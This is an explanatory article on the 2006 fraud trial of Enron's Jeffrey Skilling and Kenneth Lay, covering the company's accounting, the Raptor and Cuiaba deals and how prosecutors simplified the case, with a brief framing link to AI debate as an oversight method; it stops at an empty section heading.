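# How prosecutors simplified the Enron case against Skilling and Lay, and what it shows about refuting a complex deception

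## Enron, the two defendants and the charges

Enron was an energy company in Houston, Texas, and the seventh largest corporation in the United States before it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. In 2006 the federal government tried two of its former chief executives, Jeffrey Skilling and Kenneth Lay, for deceiving investors about the state of the business. Enron's accounts were extremely complex, but the prosecutor John Hueston told the jury in his opening statement that the case was simple and was about lies and choices, not accounting, according to Famous Trials, an online history of well-known court cases. On 25 May 2006 the jury convicted Lay on all six counts and Skilling on 19 of 28, according to the Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Former Enron Chief Executives Ken Lay, Jeff Skilling* (2006).

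The trial raises the question of whether exposing a few lies can defeat a deception too complex for those judging it to follow. Researchers who work on AI debate assume, roughly, that it can. AI debate is a proposed way to supervise strong AI systems, in which two of them argue opposite sides before a weaker judge.

### What Enron did and how it fell

Two natural gas pipeline companies merged in 1985 to form Enron, which grew through the 1990s largely by trading energy, according to the government's Supreme Court brief (Department of Justice, *Skilling v. United States*). *United States of America v. Jeffrey K Skilling* (Prado, 2009), the federal appeals court opinion on Skilling's convictions, describes four main businesses at the time of the bankruptcy. Wholesale bought and sold energy and accounted for nearly 90% of revenue. Enron Energy Services (EES) sold energy at retail. Enron Broadband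 Services (EBS) bought and sold bandwidth, the network capacity to carry data. The fourth business owned pipelines and other energy networks, but the specific frauds that prosecutors alleged against Skilling concerned the other three.

EES and EBS were much smaller than Wholesale, but Enron's share price depended on them. In early 1999 Enron's shares traded at about 25 times annual earnings per share. According to the Department of Justice, Skilling wanted investors to pay a higher multiple, knew that the trading business could not justify one, and so presented the two newer divisions as the source of future growth. EBS lost money in every quarter of its existence, and by early 2001 Enron's staff predicted that EES would eventually lose more than $1 billion.

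Enron could not easily admit to losses like these. Stock analysts published forecasts of its earnings per share, and a company's share price usually dropped when its earnings fell short of such forecasts. Enron's credit rating mattered even more. In the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* of Skilling in February 2004, prosecutors explained that Enron needed an investment-grade rating, which signals a low risk of default, to enter into trading contracts and keep its credit lines with major banks. The prosecution saw this dependence as a reason to lie. The defence used it to argue that panic can destroy a company that relies on its lenders' confidence. Skilling told Congress in 2002 that Enron had suffered from a liquidity problem after people got scared.

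The share price rose from about $30 in early 1998 to over $80 in January 2001, then fell below $60 by late March. That month *Fortune* published an article by the journalist Bethany McLean headlined "Is Enron Overpriced?" Marketplace's *Looking back at Enron's collapse, 25 years later* (2026) recalls that she had asked Wall Street analysts how Enron made its money, and many of them shrugged. Skilling resigned without warning in August, and the company was bankrupt within four months. The dates below come from the court papers, Famous Trials and the Los Angeles Times' *Count By Count, the Charges Against Lay and Skilling*.

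| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 August 2001 | Skilling resigns after six months as chief executive, and Lay takes the post back |
| 16 October 2001 | Enron announces losses of about $1 billion and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity |
| 8 November 2001 | Enron says that it will correct its accounts back to 1997, which removes $586 million of reported profit |
| 28 November 2001 | Enron's credit rating falls to "junk" |
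| 2 December 2001 | Enron files for bankruptcy |
| 14 January 2004 | Andrew Fastow, the former finance chief, pleads guilty and agrees to cooperate |
| 18 February 2004 | A grand jury indicts Skilling together with Richard Causey, the former chief accounting officer |
| 7 July 2004 | The grand jury adds Lay to the case |
| 28 December 2005 | Causey pleads guilty |
| 30 January 2006 | Jury selection begins in Houston |
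| 28 March 2006 | The prosecution finishes presenting its case |
| 17 May 2006 | The jury begins to deliberate |
| 25 May 2006 | The jury returns its verdict |

### The people

Skilling advised Enron as a McKinsey consultant before the company hired him in 1990, and he founded its Wholesale business. He became president and chief operating officer in 1997 and chief executive in February 2001. Lay, the chairman, was chief executive both before and after him. Hueston (2007), in *Behind the scenes of the Enron trial*, wrote that most employees would have called Skilling "hands on", while Lay rarely went into detail and cared more about regulation and politics. Hueston had prosecuted both men, but he had no reason to slant this point in his favor, because a chief executive who leaves the books to others can plausibly say that he did not know what was in them.

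Prosecutors alleged that Skilling made a profit of more than $89 million from selling Enron stock and options between 1998 and 2001. Lay made more than $217 million from such sales over the same period, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Enron Chairman and Chief Executive Officer Kenneth L. Lay Charged* (2004).

Three finance officers under Skilling and Lay pleaded guilty before the trial. Fastow ran the LJM partnerships, which traded with Enron, while he was Enron's chief financial officer. Causey managed the company's accounting practices. He had come from Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, where his job had included selling audit services to Enron. Ben Glisan, the treasurer, created the Raptors, companies funded mainly with Enron's own stock that were supposed to insure it against falls in the value of its investments. Fastow and Glisan testified against their former superiors.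 Causey, who knew the accounts best, was not on the prosecution's witness list as the trial approached, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Top Enron Figures Head to Court*.

The Enron Task Force, a team of federal prosecutors and FBI and IRS agents, began investigating the company in January 2002. Sean Berkowitz, a prosecutor from Chicago, became its director in July 2005, and Kathryn Ruemmler, from Washington, became his deputy. According to the Department of Justice's *Kathryn Ruemmler Named Task Force Deputy Director* (2005), both were assigned to the trial, with Hueston as co-lead prosecutor.

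Daniel Petrocelli, best known for winning a civil suit against O. J. Simpson, led Skilling's defence. He told the jury that there had been no evil at Enron to see or hear, and blamed the collapse on the press and on short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. Michael Ramsey defended Lay. Michigan Public (2006) reported that illness kept Ramsey away for much of the trial, but that he returned to deliver part of the closing argument.

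Judge Sim Lake, a former army prosecutor whom President Reagan appointed to the federal bench in 1988, presided. In *A Model Trial Judge*, his former law clerk Elrod (2017) affectionately describes him as a strict timekeeper.

### Mark-to-market accounting

Some of the disputed profits came from mark-to-market accounting, in which a company books a contract's estimated future profit immediately and revises it as the estimate changes.

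Suppose that an energy company agrees to supply a factory with power for five years. The factory will pay $10 million at the end of each year, and the company expects to spend $8 million a year on the power. Under ordinary accounting the company books $2 million of profit each year as it delivers. Under mark-to-market accounting it adds up all five years of expected profit on the day it signs. It first discounts each year's profit, because a dollar due in five years is worth less than a dollar today. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the sum in millions of dollars is:

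2/1.1 + 2/1.1² + 2/1.1³ + 2/1.1⁴ + 2/1.1⁵ ≈ 7.6

So the company reports a profit of $7.6 million in the current quarter, although the factory has not yet paid anything. That figure depends heavily on the staff's forecast of power costs. If they forecast $7.5 million a year instead of $8 million, the profit on signing rises to $9.5 million, with no change in the contract.

If a forecast proves too optimistic, the company must later report a loss. Suppose that after one year the expected cost of power rises to $10.5 million, so that the company now expects to lose half a million dollars in each of the four remaining years. It had valued those years at $6.3 million and must now value them at minus $1.6 million. It must immediately report the difference as a loss of $7.9 million, which is more than the entire profit it announced on signing. Managers who do not want to report such a loss will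 be tempted to leave the old forecast unchanged.

Mark-to-market accounting is lawful, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock market, approved it for Enron's gas trading in 1992. But an outsider can seldom tell whether a profit reported this way is right without redoing the forecast. In late 2000 Californian utilities stopped paying fees that Enron had already booked as profit at EES. On the government's case, as Prado summarised it, ordinary accounting rules then required Enron to record a loss of hundreds of millions of dollars.

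### The offences

The July 2004 indictment contained 53 counts against Skilling, Lay and Causey combined, the Sun Journal reported. Causey's plea removed him from the trial, and prosecutors dropped several other counts. That left the jury to decide 28 counts against Skilling and six against Lay, including one conspiracy count against both.

| Offence | Meaning | Counts against Skilling | Counts against Lay |
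|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | Agreeing with others to commit securities fraud and wire fraud | 1 | 1 |
| Securities fraud | Deceiving people in connection with the purchase or sale of shares or other securities | 12 | 3 |
| Wire fraud | Using electronic communications to carry out a scheme to defraud | 0 | 2 |
| False statements to auditors | Misleading the accountants who check the company's books | 5 | 0 |
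| Insider trading | Trading shares on important information that the public lacks | 10 | 0 |

Conspiracy and wire fraud carried up to five years in prison per count, and the other offences up to ten. Lay also faced four counts about his personal bank loans, and Judge Lake decided those counts without a jury.

The conspiracy count was the broadest. Prosecutors gave the jury three possible aims for the conspiracy: securities fraud, wire fraud to take money or property, and wire fraud to deprive Enron and its shareholders of the loyal service its executives owed them. Lawyers call the last one honest-services fraud, which the Supreme Court limited to bribes and kickbacks in 2010.

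In the Los Angeles Times list, one of Skilling's twelve counts of securities fraud concerned the Raptors, six concerned annual and quarterly reports that Enron filed with the SEC, and five concerned what he told analysts at a conference and on conference calls in 2001. His five counts of false statements to auditors rested on letters he had signed for Arthur Andersen. The filings and letters made Enron's accounts part of the trial, however simply the prosecutors described their case. Lay's counts depended much more on what he said in calls to analysts and a credit rating agency in October 2001, and in talks to employees. Prosecutors could charge the talks as wire fraud because he gave them over the internet and by video link.

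### What the jury had to find

The elements of a count are the facts that prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt to win a conviction. If jurors reasonably doubt even one element, they must acquit on that count, even if they are sure of the others and believe the defendant is probably guilty.

Judge Lake gave the jury four elements for securities fraud. Courts word the list differently. The Ninth Circuit, a different appeals court, combines several requirements in the first element of its model instruction, *15.47 Securities Fraud*. In substance, when the charge rests on a statement, prosecutors have to prove that the statement was false or misleading, material, and connected to securities, and that the defendant knew what he was doing and meant to deceive.

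A statement can mislead by what it leaves out, so a defendant is not protected just because what he said was true. The law gives predictions more protection. Judge Lake told the jurors that a prediction does not become untrue because it turns out wrong. They could treat one as untrue only if the government proved that the defendant did not believe it when he made it or knowingly concealed important bad news at the time. This rule mattered a good deal because the case involved many remarks about targets and growth.

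Materiality means importance to an investor. The government had to prove that the misstated or omitted fact could reasonably be expected to lead someone to buy or avoid Enron stock, given everything else that investors knew. Skilling's lawyers argued that any falsehoods in his remarks to analysts were immaterial in content and context.

Knowledge and intent was the hardest element for the prosecution to prove. The defendant had to act "knowingly", which excludes mistake and accident, and "willfully", with a purpose to disobey or disregard the law. Jurors could infer knowledge if he had deliberately closed his eyes to something obvious, but carelessness and bad business judgment did not count as intent to defraud. Good faith was a complete defence. It could include reliance on an accountant or a lawyer, and the jury was to weigh, among other things, whether that adviser had all the relevant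 facts the defendant had. This instruction helped the defence because Arthur Andersen had audited Enron's books, and an executive who told his auditors everything and believed their answer was not guilty even if the answer was wrong.

The link to securities was the easiest part, because Enron's shares traded on the New York Stock Exchange and investors closely followed the estimates analysts drew from the company's guidance.

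If an executive tells analysts that a new division has 10,000 customers when its billing list holds 900, the list shows that the statement is false, and a juror needs no training to see why an investor would care. Prosecutors must still prove that the executive knew the real number. If a subordinate gave him the wrong figure and he believed it, the jury has to acquit him. If he instead says that the division earned $7.6 million on a contract it signed last week, nobody can call the statement false without first deciding whether the forecast behind it was honest and whether the accounting rules allowed the company to book the profit.

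## The hidden deals and the accounting case they offered

Enron's deals with Andrew Fastow's LJM partnerships added more than $1 billion to its reported results, and nobody could call that amount false without settling difficult accounting questions. Enron made more than 20 such deals between June 1999 and June 2001, according to *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002). The board had asked the three, all Enron directors, to investigate the partnerships as the company collapsed. In about three months, their lawyers read more than 430,000 pages and interviewed more than 65 people. The directors still warned that their roughly 35 pages on the Raptor deals were only a summary.

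In a trial about the accounting, jurors would have had to learn much of the same material and then decide, for each deal, whether the accountants had broken the rules and whether Skilling knew it.

### Special-purpose entities and the 3% rule

A special-purpose entity (SPE) is a separate company set up for a narrow financial purpose. Normally a company that controls another must consolidate it, which means adding the other company's assets, debts and losses to its own accounts. In the late 1990s, accounting rules let a company leave an SPE out of its accounts if an independent investor controlled the SPE, put in at least 3% of its capital, and kept that money at risk throughout the deal.

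Suppose an SPE buys a power plant from a company for $100 million. It borrows $97 million, and an outside investor puts in the other $3 million. If the investor could lose the $3 million, the company can report a sale and keep the $97 million of debt off its balance sheet. But if the company has quietly promised the investor his money back, he has nothing at risk, and the company must put the plant and the debt back on its balance sheet.

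The rule was less exact than it looks. The SEC's staff treated 3% as a minimum, and the right amount for each SPE depended on the circumstances. Powers and colleagues called control a subjective standard. Andersen and the SEC also described the 3% differently. Andersen measured it against an SPE's total assets, while the SEC, in its civil complaint against Lay, Skilling and Causey, called it a share of the SPE's equity.

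### How Raptor I worked

By late 1999 Enron's stakes in many other companies had risen dramatically in value. Enron marked these stakes to market every quarter, so any later fall would cut its reported profit. Skilling wanted to protect the gains. The stakes were too large and too hard to sell for an outside firm to insure, so a team led by Ben Glisan designed an SPE to do it. They called the SPE Talon, and the arrangement became known as Raptor I.

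Enron and LJM2 funded Talon in April 2000. LJM2 put in $30 million in cash, which was to serve as the independent investment. Enron put in a $50 million promissory note. It also put in its own shares and contracts to receive more of them, which together were worth about $537 million at market prices. Talon could not sell or hedge the shares for three years, so Enron valued them at about 35% below the market price. In return, Talon gave Enron a $400 million note.

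The people who designed Talon understood that it would do no hedging until LJM2 had received $41 million, or a return of 30% a year if that was more. Powers and colleagues did not find this condition in Talon's documents. To produce the money, Enron paid Talon $41 million for a "put", which gave Enron the right to sell Talon about 7.2 million Enron shares at a fixed price of $57.50 each in October 2000. Enron's shares were trading at $68 when it bought the put, so the put would pay out only if they fell by more than 15%. Talon could treat the fee as income and pass it on to LJM2, which would recover its $30 million investment and make $11 million in profit.

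Skilling called the put a form of self-insurance, but it was poor insurance at that price. Apart from Enron stock, Talon had only $71 million to pay with, enough to cover a fall of about $10 a share below $57.50. Enron and Talon ended the put early, as of 3 August 2000, and LJM2 still received its $41 million. LJM2 told its investors this was a return of 193% a year.

Talon's compliance with the 3% rule now depended on whether the $41 million included a return *of* LJM2's capital or was only a return *on* it. In the first case, LJM2 had taken its money out and Talon no longer had an independent investor. In the second, the payment was profit and the original $30 million was still in Talon. Andersen approved the payment after Enron described it as a return on capital, according to Prado's opinion for the appeals court. Fastow was franker with LJM2's investors, telling them in April 2001 that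 the partnership "had already received its return of and on capital."

Talon could now insure Enron's investments. It did so mainly through swaps, under which it would pay Enron for any fall in an investment's value and keep any rise. One investment was a large stake in Avici Systems, an internet company. Enron's staff dated all the Raptor I swaps 3 August 2000, the day Avici's shares peaked at $162.50, but they settled the terms of many, if not all, of the swaps only in mid-September, when the shares were at about $95. The earlier date let Enron offset a loss of nearly $75 million that had already happened.

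Even this had an arguable explanation. Andersen wanted Enron to repeat the 3% calculation every time Talon made a new deal, so giving the deals a single date meant doing the calculation only once. Powers and colleagues found no direct evidence of why Enron chose 3 August. Enron and Talon had also ended the put as of that date, so the defence could have said that it was the first day Talon was free to hedge. LJM2, which managed Talon, should in theory have objected to insuring a loss after the event, but it already had its money back.

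### Why the hedge failed

A hedge works only if the insurer can pay. Talon's assets at market prices, in millions of dollars, were 537 in Enron stock, 50 in Enron's note and 30 in cash. It owed Enron 400. So the losses it could absorb came to:

537 + 50 + 30 − 400 = 217

That figure depended on Enron's share price. A 20% fall in the shares would have cut it by $107 million, and a fall of about 40% would have wiped it out. Every fall in the value of Enron's investments also increased what Talon owed. Enron would therefore lose its insurance if its shares and its investments fell together, which they did in late 2000 and early 2001. Raptor III was even weaker because it held shares in the New Power Company, the company whose shares it was supposed to insure.

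Enron kept propping up the Raptors. In October 2000 it promised to compensate Talon if the Enron shares fell below $81, so it was insuring its own insurer. By late March 2001 the Raptors were $504 million short. Enron pledged them more of its stock, let the stronger ones cover the weaker ones, and reported a loss of only $36.6 million. It closed them in September 2001 at a pre-tax cost of $710 million, a large part of the loss it announced on 16 October.

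Powers and colleagues worked out what Enron's pre-tax profit would have been without the Raptors. The table leaves out the cost of closing them.

| Quarter | Reported profit ($ million) | Profit without the Raptors ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2000 | 364 | 295 |
| Fourth quarter 2000 | 286 | −176 |
| First quarter 2001 | 536 | 281 |
| Second quarter 2001 | 530 | 490 |
| Third quarter 2001 | −210 | −461 |
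| Total | 1,506 | 429 |

The comparison is a little unfair to Enron, which might have limited its losses some other way without the Raptors. But the gap is very large, and it shows why prosecutors might have wanted to build their case on the Raptors. Before they could use the table, they had to persuade a jury that Talon did not count as an independent company.

### The sale of Cuiaba

Other LJM deals were much simpler. Enron owned 65% of a company building a power plant in Cuiaba, Brazil. Enron wanted to reduce its stake but struggled to find a buyer, partly because construction was going badly. In September 1999 it sold LJM1 13% of the company, along with the right to appoint a director, for $11.3 million.

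Enron still owned 52% but took the position that it no longer controlled the Brazilian company and did not have to consolidate it. That allowed Enron to mark to market part of a contract to supply the plant with gas. It booked $34 million of profit in the third quarter of 1999 and $31 million in the fourth. The total was nearly six times what LJM1 had paid, and about 11% of Enron's pre-tax profit for that half-year.

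The plant then ran into serious technical and environmental problems, and by 2001 the project was about $200 million over budget. LJM1's stake had probably lost much of its value, but Enron bought it back in August 2001 for $14.4 million. Prado put LJM1's gain at 13% plus $42,000, which roughly fits the price if the 13% was a yearly rate. Prosecutors alleged that the odd $42,000 was meant to avoid a suspiciously round number.

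Fastow said he had not wanted the stake and that Skilling had persuaded him by telling him, "You won't lose any money." If Skilling made that promise and LJM1 relied on it, LJM1 had nothing at risk. Enron would then have had to consolidate the Brazilian company, and the $65 million of profit would have disappeared. The promise was not in the deal papers, so whether they described a lawful sale or a sham depended on what the two men had said to each other.

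Powers and colleagues could not determine whether Enron had promised in advance to buy back LJM1's stake. An employee who reported to Fastow said he had told her there was a clear understanding that Enron would do so if no other buyer appeared. The employee who negotiated the buyback said Enron needed the board seat that came with the stake. LJM1 had never filled that seat, which left a board of three. Enron was quarrelling with the other shareholder over costs, and that shareholder's director could stop all business by walking out of meetings. Skilling said Enron bought the stake back because staff in Brazil had misled LJM1 about the project when they sold it the stake.

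None of these explanations accounts well for the price. The sale agreement capped what LJM1 could earn but set no minimum, and Enron calculated the price to give LJM1 the maximum. Enron's other deals with the LJM partnerships are also suspicious. Enron sold them seven assets in the last two quarters of 1999 and later bought back five. The partnerships made money on every deal, including some where the asset had apparently lost value. Prosecutors alleged a similar promise behind Enron's sale of power barges in Nigeria. Fastow said he kept a handwritten list of such promises, which he called Global Galactic.

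### What prosecutors would have had to prove

The table lists the main disputes in each deal. Skilling's side raised some of the answers at trial, and others come from what witnesses told Powers and colleagues.

| Deal | What prosecutors would have had to prove | Answer open to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Raptor I | LJM2 had nothing at risk after it received $41 million | Andersen accepted the payment as a return on capital, so the $30 million was still invested |
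| Raptor I | The put had no business purpose | It insured Enron against a fall in its own shares |
| Raptor I | Enron backdated the Avici swap to hide a loss | A single date avoided repeated 3% calculations |
| Cuiaba | Skilling promised that LJM1 would not lose money | Fastow misinterpreted what Skilling said |
| Cuiaba | The promise took away LJM1's risk | An oral promise of this kind had no legal force |
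| Cuiaba | Enron bought the stake back to keep the promise | Enron needed the board seat |

The argument about legal force has some merit, because if Enron could have broken its promise without consequences, LJM1 still risked losing money. But Fastow was Enron's finance chief and repeatedly did deals with the company, so he had good reason to trust a promise that no court would enforce. Schulzke (2015), in *Wink, Wink, Nudge Judge*, recounts that Judge Lake refused a defence request to tell jurors how to decide whether such side deals were valid and how Enron should have recorded them.

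Even if prosecutors won every point in the table, they still had to prove that Skilling knew the accounting was wrong. Here the defence could point to everyone who had approved it. Andersen's accountants helped design the Raptors and charged about $1.3 million for that work. The law firm Vinson & Elkins prepared the documents. Another accounting firm, PwC, gave an opinion supporting the discount on the shares in Talon.

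Such approval shows good faith only if the advisers knew the important facts. The government said Enron had not told Andersen that nobody bargained over the values at which Talon insured Enron's assets, or that LJM was not a real third party. The second claim is hard to accept in full. Causey told directors in May 2000 that Andersen had spent considerable time studying how LJM2 was governed, so its accountants can hardly have missed Fastow's role. Powers and colleagues thought Andersen was in a position to understand every critical feature of the Raptors, but they thought less highly of its advice. In December 2000 Andersen's local team approved a temporary guarantee among the four Raptors, and its memorandum mentioned consulting two partners in Chicago. A version amended in October 2001 recorded that those partners had considered the guarantee impermissible.

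The board's approval was also awkward for both sides. The directors let Fastow run LJM knowing he had a conflict of interest, and Skilling and Lay then formally waived Enron's conduct rules for him. When the board's finance committee discussed Raptor I in May 2000, the corporate secretary wrote on the presentation: "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L volatility." This meant that Enron would keep the risk of losses but report steadier profits. A juror could read the note as proof that the executives had been open with the directors, or that everyone in the room knew the hedge gave Enron no real protection. But the directors had not heard everything. Their papers mentioned LJM2's 30% return and left out the $41 million minimum, and the appeals court found no evidence that the board had approved any secret side deals.

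### Whether following the rules is a defence

Convincing the jury that Enron's accountants followed every rule would have helped Skilling a great deal, but it would not have guaranteed an acquittal. The leading decision on this point is Friendly (1969), in *United States of America v. Carl J. Simon*, an appeals court opinion about three auditors of Continental, a vending machine company.

Continental's president, Harold Roth, had the company lend money to an affiliate, Valley, which lent it to him to trade stocks. By the time the auditors signed the accounts for 1962, Valley owed Continental $3.9 million, and the auditors knew that Roth could not repay the money. The accounts disclosed in a footnote that marketable securities secured the debt, but not that about 80% of them were Continental's own shares and bonds, or that Roth had the money. Much as in the Raptors, the security would lose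 value if the company got into trouble, which was when it would be needed. Within days of the accounts going out, the securities were worth only $395,000.

The auditors called eight eminent accountants, who testified that accounting principles did not require them to disclose either fact. The auditors asked the judge to tell jurors that they could convict only if the accounts were unfair according to those principles. He refused, and said the critical test was whether the accounts as a whole fairly presented the company's position. He said compliance with accounting standards could be very persuasive evidence of honesty and accuracy, but not conclusive. The jury convicted all three men, and Friendly upheld the verdict.

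Friendly reasoned that accounting principles tell an accountant what to do in the usual case, when he has no reason to doubt that managers are honest. But an accountant who knows that the president is looting the company must disclose it. Friendly also noted that the eight experts had relied only on the need for auditors to make an honest judgment, not on specific rules. A defendant who could show the jury a rule that plainly allowed what he did would have a stronger case.

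*Simon* also gives some idea of how jurors cope with this kind of evidence. Although the case depended largely on one footnote about one debt, the jury reported a deadlock on the first evening and then asked whether anyone else had a prior claim on the securities. The trial judge replied with a long summary of the conflicting evidence.

Schulzke, who teaches accounting and law, traces the same approach through later decisions in the Eighth and Ninth Circuits and a federal court in Delaware. Skilling's lawyers tried to use the part more favourable to defendants, asking Lake to tell the jury that compliance with accounting principles was highly persuasive evidence both that Enron's statements were not false and that the defendants had acted in good faith. Lake declined. He told jurors that breaking an accounting requirement was not in itself a crime, and that they could consider whether the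 defendants had followed such requirements when deciding on intent.

Schulzke complains that this stopped jurors from using the accounting rules to decide whether Enron's statements were misleading. He has a point, since the judge in *Simon* had allowed the evidence on both questions. But he overstates the problem when he says that jurors could treat obeying the rules, but not breaking them, as a sign of guilt, because Lake's instruction covered both.

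The defence paid two accounting experts a total of more than $1.1 million, and both testified that Enron's accounts complied with the rules overall. The prosecution called no accounting expert. When the prosecutor Sean Berkowitz asked one of the defence's experts, Walter Rush, about misleading an auditor, Rush answered that accounting principles do not address misleading people, or integrity. His answer helped the prosecution, because the jurors had to decide whether Skilling and Lay had misled investors, and the defence's own expert had told them that the accounting rules did not cover that.

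### What other investigators found

The jury never had to rule on each accounting question, so other investigations are the best check on whether Enron's accounts were false. Enron's own correction of November 2001 is especially strong evidence because it was so damaging to the company. According to Powers and colleagues' figures, most of the $586 million in past profits that the correction removed came from two entities that had failed the 3% test.

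| Year | Profit first reported ($ million) | Reduction for the two entities ($ million) | Debt added ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 105 | 28 | 711 |
| 1998 | 703 | 133 | 561 |
| 1999 | 893 | 248 | 685 |
| 2000 | 979 | 99 | 628 |

The larger failure was Chewco, a partnership that one of Fastow's subordinates ran. It accounted for $405 million of the $508 million reduction in the table. Enron had found no outside investor for it, and Chewco's independent capital was less than half of what the rule required, a shortfall of at least $6.6 million. The other entity was an SPE that LJM1 had funded in 1999 to hedge Enron's shares in an internet company, Rhythms NetConnections. Andersen's chief executive later told Congress that his firm had been wrong to approve that SPE.

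The lost profits in the table came from neither the Raptors nor Cuiaba, so the correction did not prove the case against them. Enron did admit a separate error over the Raptors, which had inflated shareholders' equity by $1 billion. It had given the Raptors its own stock in exchange for IOUs and counted the IOUs as new capital. A company has not raised any money until it is paid for its shares, and by September 2001 Enron and Andersen agreed that the entries were wrong. But this error concerned equity and did not settle whether the profits from the hedges were false.

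Powers and colleagues concluded that Enron had been "hedging with itself" and had overstated its profits by almost $1 billion over five quarters. The SEC also alleged more than $1 billion of fictitious earnings. Powers and his two colleagues had some incentive to be hard on Enron's managers, since the board had appointed all three investigators and one of them, Herbert Winokur, had chaired the finance committee that considered Raptor I. However, Winokur took no part in the conclusions about the board, and the other two criticised it sharply.

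The bankruptcy court's examiner, Neal Batson, had wider powers to investigate Enron's SPEs. *Final Report of Neal Batson, Court-Appointed Examiner* (Batson, 2003) summarises his earlier finding that Enron had used SPEs together with six accounting techniques to manipulate its accounts, in violation of accounting principles. He also thought there was enough evidence for a court to find that Andersen had been negligent and had helped Enron's officers breach their duties. This weakens the defence that the auditors had approved everything, but does not defeat it, because an executive can honestly rely on a negligent accountant.

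Together these findings make it very likely that Enron's accounts were false by a wide margin, but they fall short of what a criminal jury would have needed. Batson asked only whether a court could reach a given conclusion on the evidence. Powers and colleagues, with accounting advice from Deloitte & Touche, listed seven problems with the Raptors and wrote that the deals "appear to violate or raise serious issues under several accounting rules".

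## How the case was narrowed, and what earlier trials had taught

Between December 2005 and March 2006 the Enron Task Force lost one defendant to a guilty plea and dropped 17 witnesses and eight counts. These cuts removed much of the planned accounting testimony but left most of the charges that depended on Enron's accounts.

### Causey's guilty plea

Prosecutors had planned to try Richard Causey, who managed Enron's accounting, alongside Skilling and Lay. In February 2004 they charged him with 31 counts, including 20 of securities fraud and eight of wire fraud, the Department of Justice announced. To convict him, they would have had to explain the accounting to jurors. On 28 December 2005, less than three weeks before the trial was due to begin, he pleaded guilty to one count of securities fraud.

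Richard Causey admitted conspiring with other senior managers to mislead investors about Enron's finances in SEC filings and in calls with analysts (Department of Justice, *Former Enron Chief Accounting Officer Richard Causey Pleads Guilty to Securities Fraud*, 2005). He agreed to serve seven years in prison, with up to two years off if he cooperated fully, and to forfeit $1.25 million. As the department described it, his admission concerned what Enron had told investors, not whether any particular deal had broken an accounting rule.

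Causey's plea hurt the defence because he had prepared the case with Skilling and Lay and could best explain the accounts to a jury. In NBC News' *Enron on trial*, Skilling's lawyer, Daniel Petrocelli, complained about losing that explanation. The Associated Press (2005) reported that Skilling and Lay got two extra weeks to adjust, which moved the start of the trial to 30 January.

It also gave prosecutors a simpler case to present. They had long worried that jurors would get lost in questions such as SPE accounting, according to *Enron Prosecutors, After Plea Bargain, Can Reduce Technical Jargon in Trial*, a January 2006 newspaper report that CorpWatch reposted. With only the two former chief executives left, they could spend less time proving that an accounting treatment was fraudulent and concentrate on whether the two men knew Enron was in trouble and lied about it.

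The plea left Skilling and Lay free to blame Causey for hiding any wrongdoing from them. One former prosecutor said he would not have hesitated to do so. But their lawyers were arguing that almost nobody except Fastow had committed a crime at Enron, so they instead described Causey as an innocent man whom prosecutors had bullied into pleading guilty. Prosecutors had spent two years questioning Fastow but had only weeks to question Causey, and they rested their case without calling him.

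Shortly before the trial, prosecutors also dropped four wire fraud counts against Skilling because they were related to the charges against Causey, according to the Los Angeles Times. Skilling then faced 31 counts and Lay seven.

### The witness list

On the day of the plea, Judge Lake told prosecutors to update their witness list. They sent it to the defence on 6 January. In the covering letter to the *Government's Revised Witness List*, Berkowitz and Stricklin (2006) removed 17 names from the list they had produced three weeks earlier and added four, without giving reasons. *Prosecutors Shift Focus on Enron* (2006), a New York Times article reposted by CorpWatch, reported that the 17 would have testified on accounting matters and included auditors and accounting managers from Enron and Andersen. It put the number of remaining witnesses at 65, but the list has 61 names, plus two unnamed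 federal agents who were to summarise evidence.

Carl Bass was one of the 17. *Death of an Accountant* (Landsman, 2003), a study of Andersen's own trial, explains that Bass belonged to the group of Andersen partners who ruled on difficult accounting questions, and that the firm's Enron team had more or less ignored the group's advice on combining the Raptors' results. Enron complained about Bass, and in February 2001 Andersen barred him from its Enron work. His testimony could have helped answer the defence's claim that the auditors had approved everything, but it would also have drawn the jury into an argument about how to apply the rules to the Raptors.

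Prosecutors did keep the accountant Tom Bauer, an Andersen partner who had worked on Enron's audit. They also added four people, including Joanne Cortez, an Enron accountant who was the last of the 22 witnesses they called. But she testified about Lay's borrowing from the company, as CBS News' *Judge Drops Some Enron Charges* reported, and jurors could follow that without understanding SPEs.

Lawyers disagreed about why prosecutors had shortened the list. Those outside the case mostly thought prosecutors feared confusing the jury. Richard Schaeffer, a defence lawyer in an earlier Enron trial, told the New York Times that explaining this kind of accounting can be boring, confusing and slow. He thought jurors found it much easier to decide whether a defendant had said something to someone.

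Prosecutors had reason to avoid the accounting even if they expected jurors to understand it. Hueston later wrote that criminal intent had been hard to prove because Skilling and Lay had clearly relied on lawyers and auditors. Petrocelli's claim that prosecutors had realised "they have no accounting fraud case" goes too far, given how much evidence there was that Enron's accounts were false.

Michael Ramsey, Lay's lawyer, suspected that prosecutors were removing people who might contradict their other witnesses. He pointed out that David Duncan, the Andersen partner in charge of Enron's audit, was missing from the witness list, and said that failing to call him would be "a thunderous silence". Duncan's absence is weak evidence for this suspicion. He had recently withdrawn a guilty plea and could still have faced new charges, so lawyers expected him to refuse to testify for either side, the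 Los Angeles Times reported.

Ramsey could have made a better argument from John Lavorato, a former trading executive. According to a defence filing, Lavorato had told the SEC that Andersen approved each of the reserves that Skilling was accused of using to manipulate profits. Lavorato lived in Canada and refused to come to Houston. His account shows that some evidence on the accounting went against the prosecutors. But he was not among the 17, and at least one of them, Bass, would probably have helped the prosecution.

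Some of the 17 may have become unnecessary once Causey pleaded guilty, but prosecutors wanted a shorter list before then. *In Enron's Wake* (Brickey, 2006), a study of corporate fraud trials, cites a Houston Chronicle report of 2 December 2005 that the government planned to trim its witnesses.

Prosecutors were also trying to add evidence. In January they asked to call four witnesses about Lay's response to oil trading losses in 1987, and to play tapes of Enron traders talking about "stealing" from Californian consumers. This evidence would have made the trial longer, but jurors could have followed it without any training. That suggests prosecutors were more concerned with avoiding confusion than with making the case as small as possible.

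### The counts dropped in March

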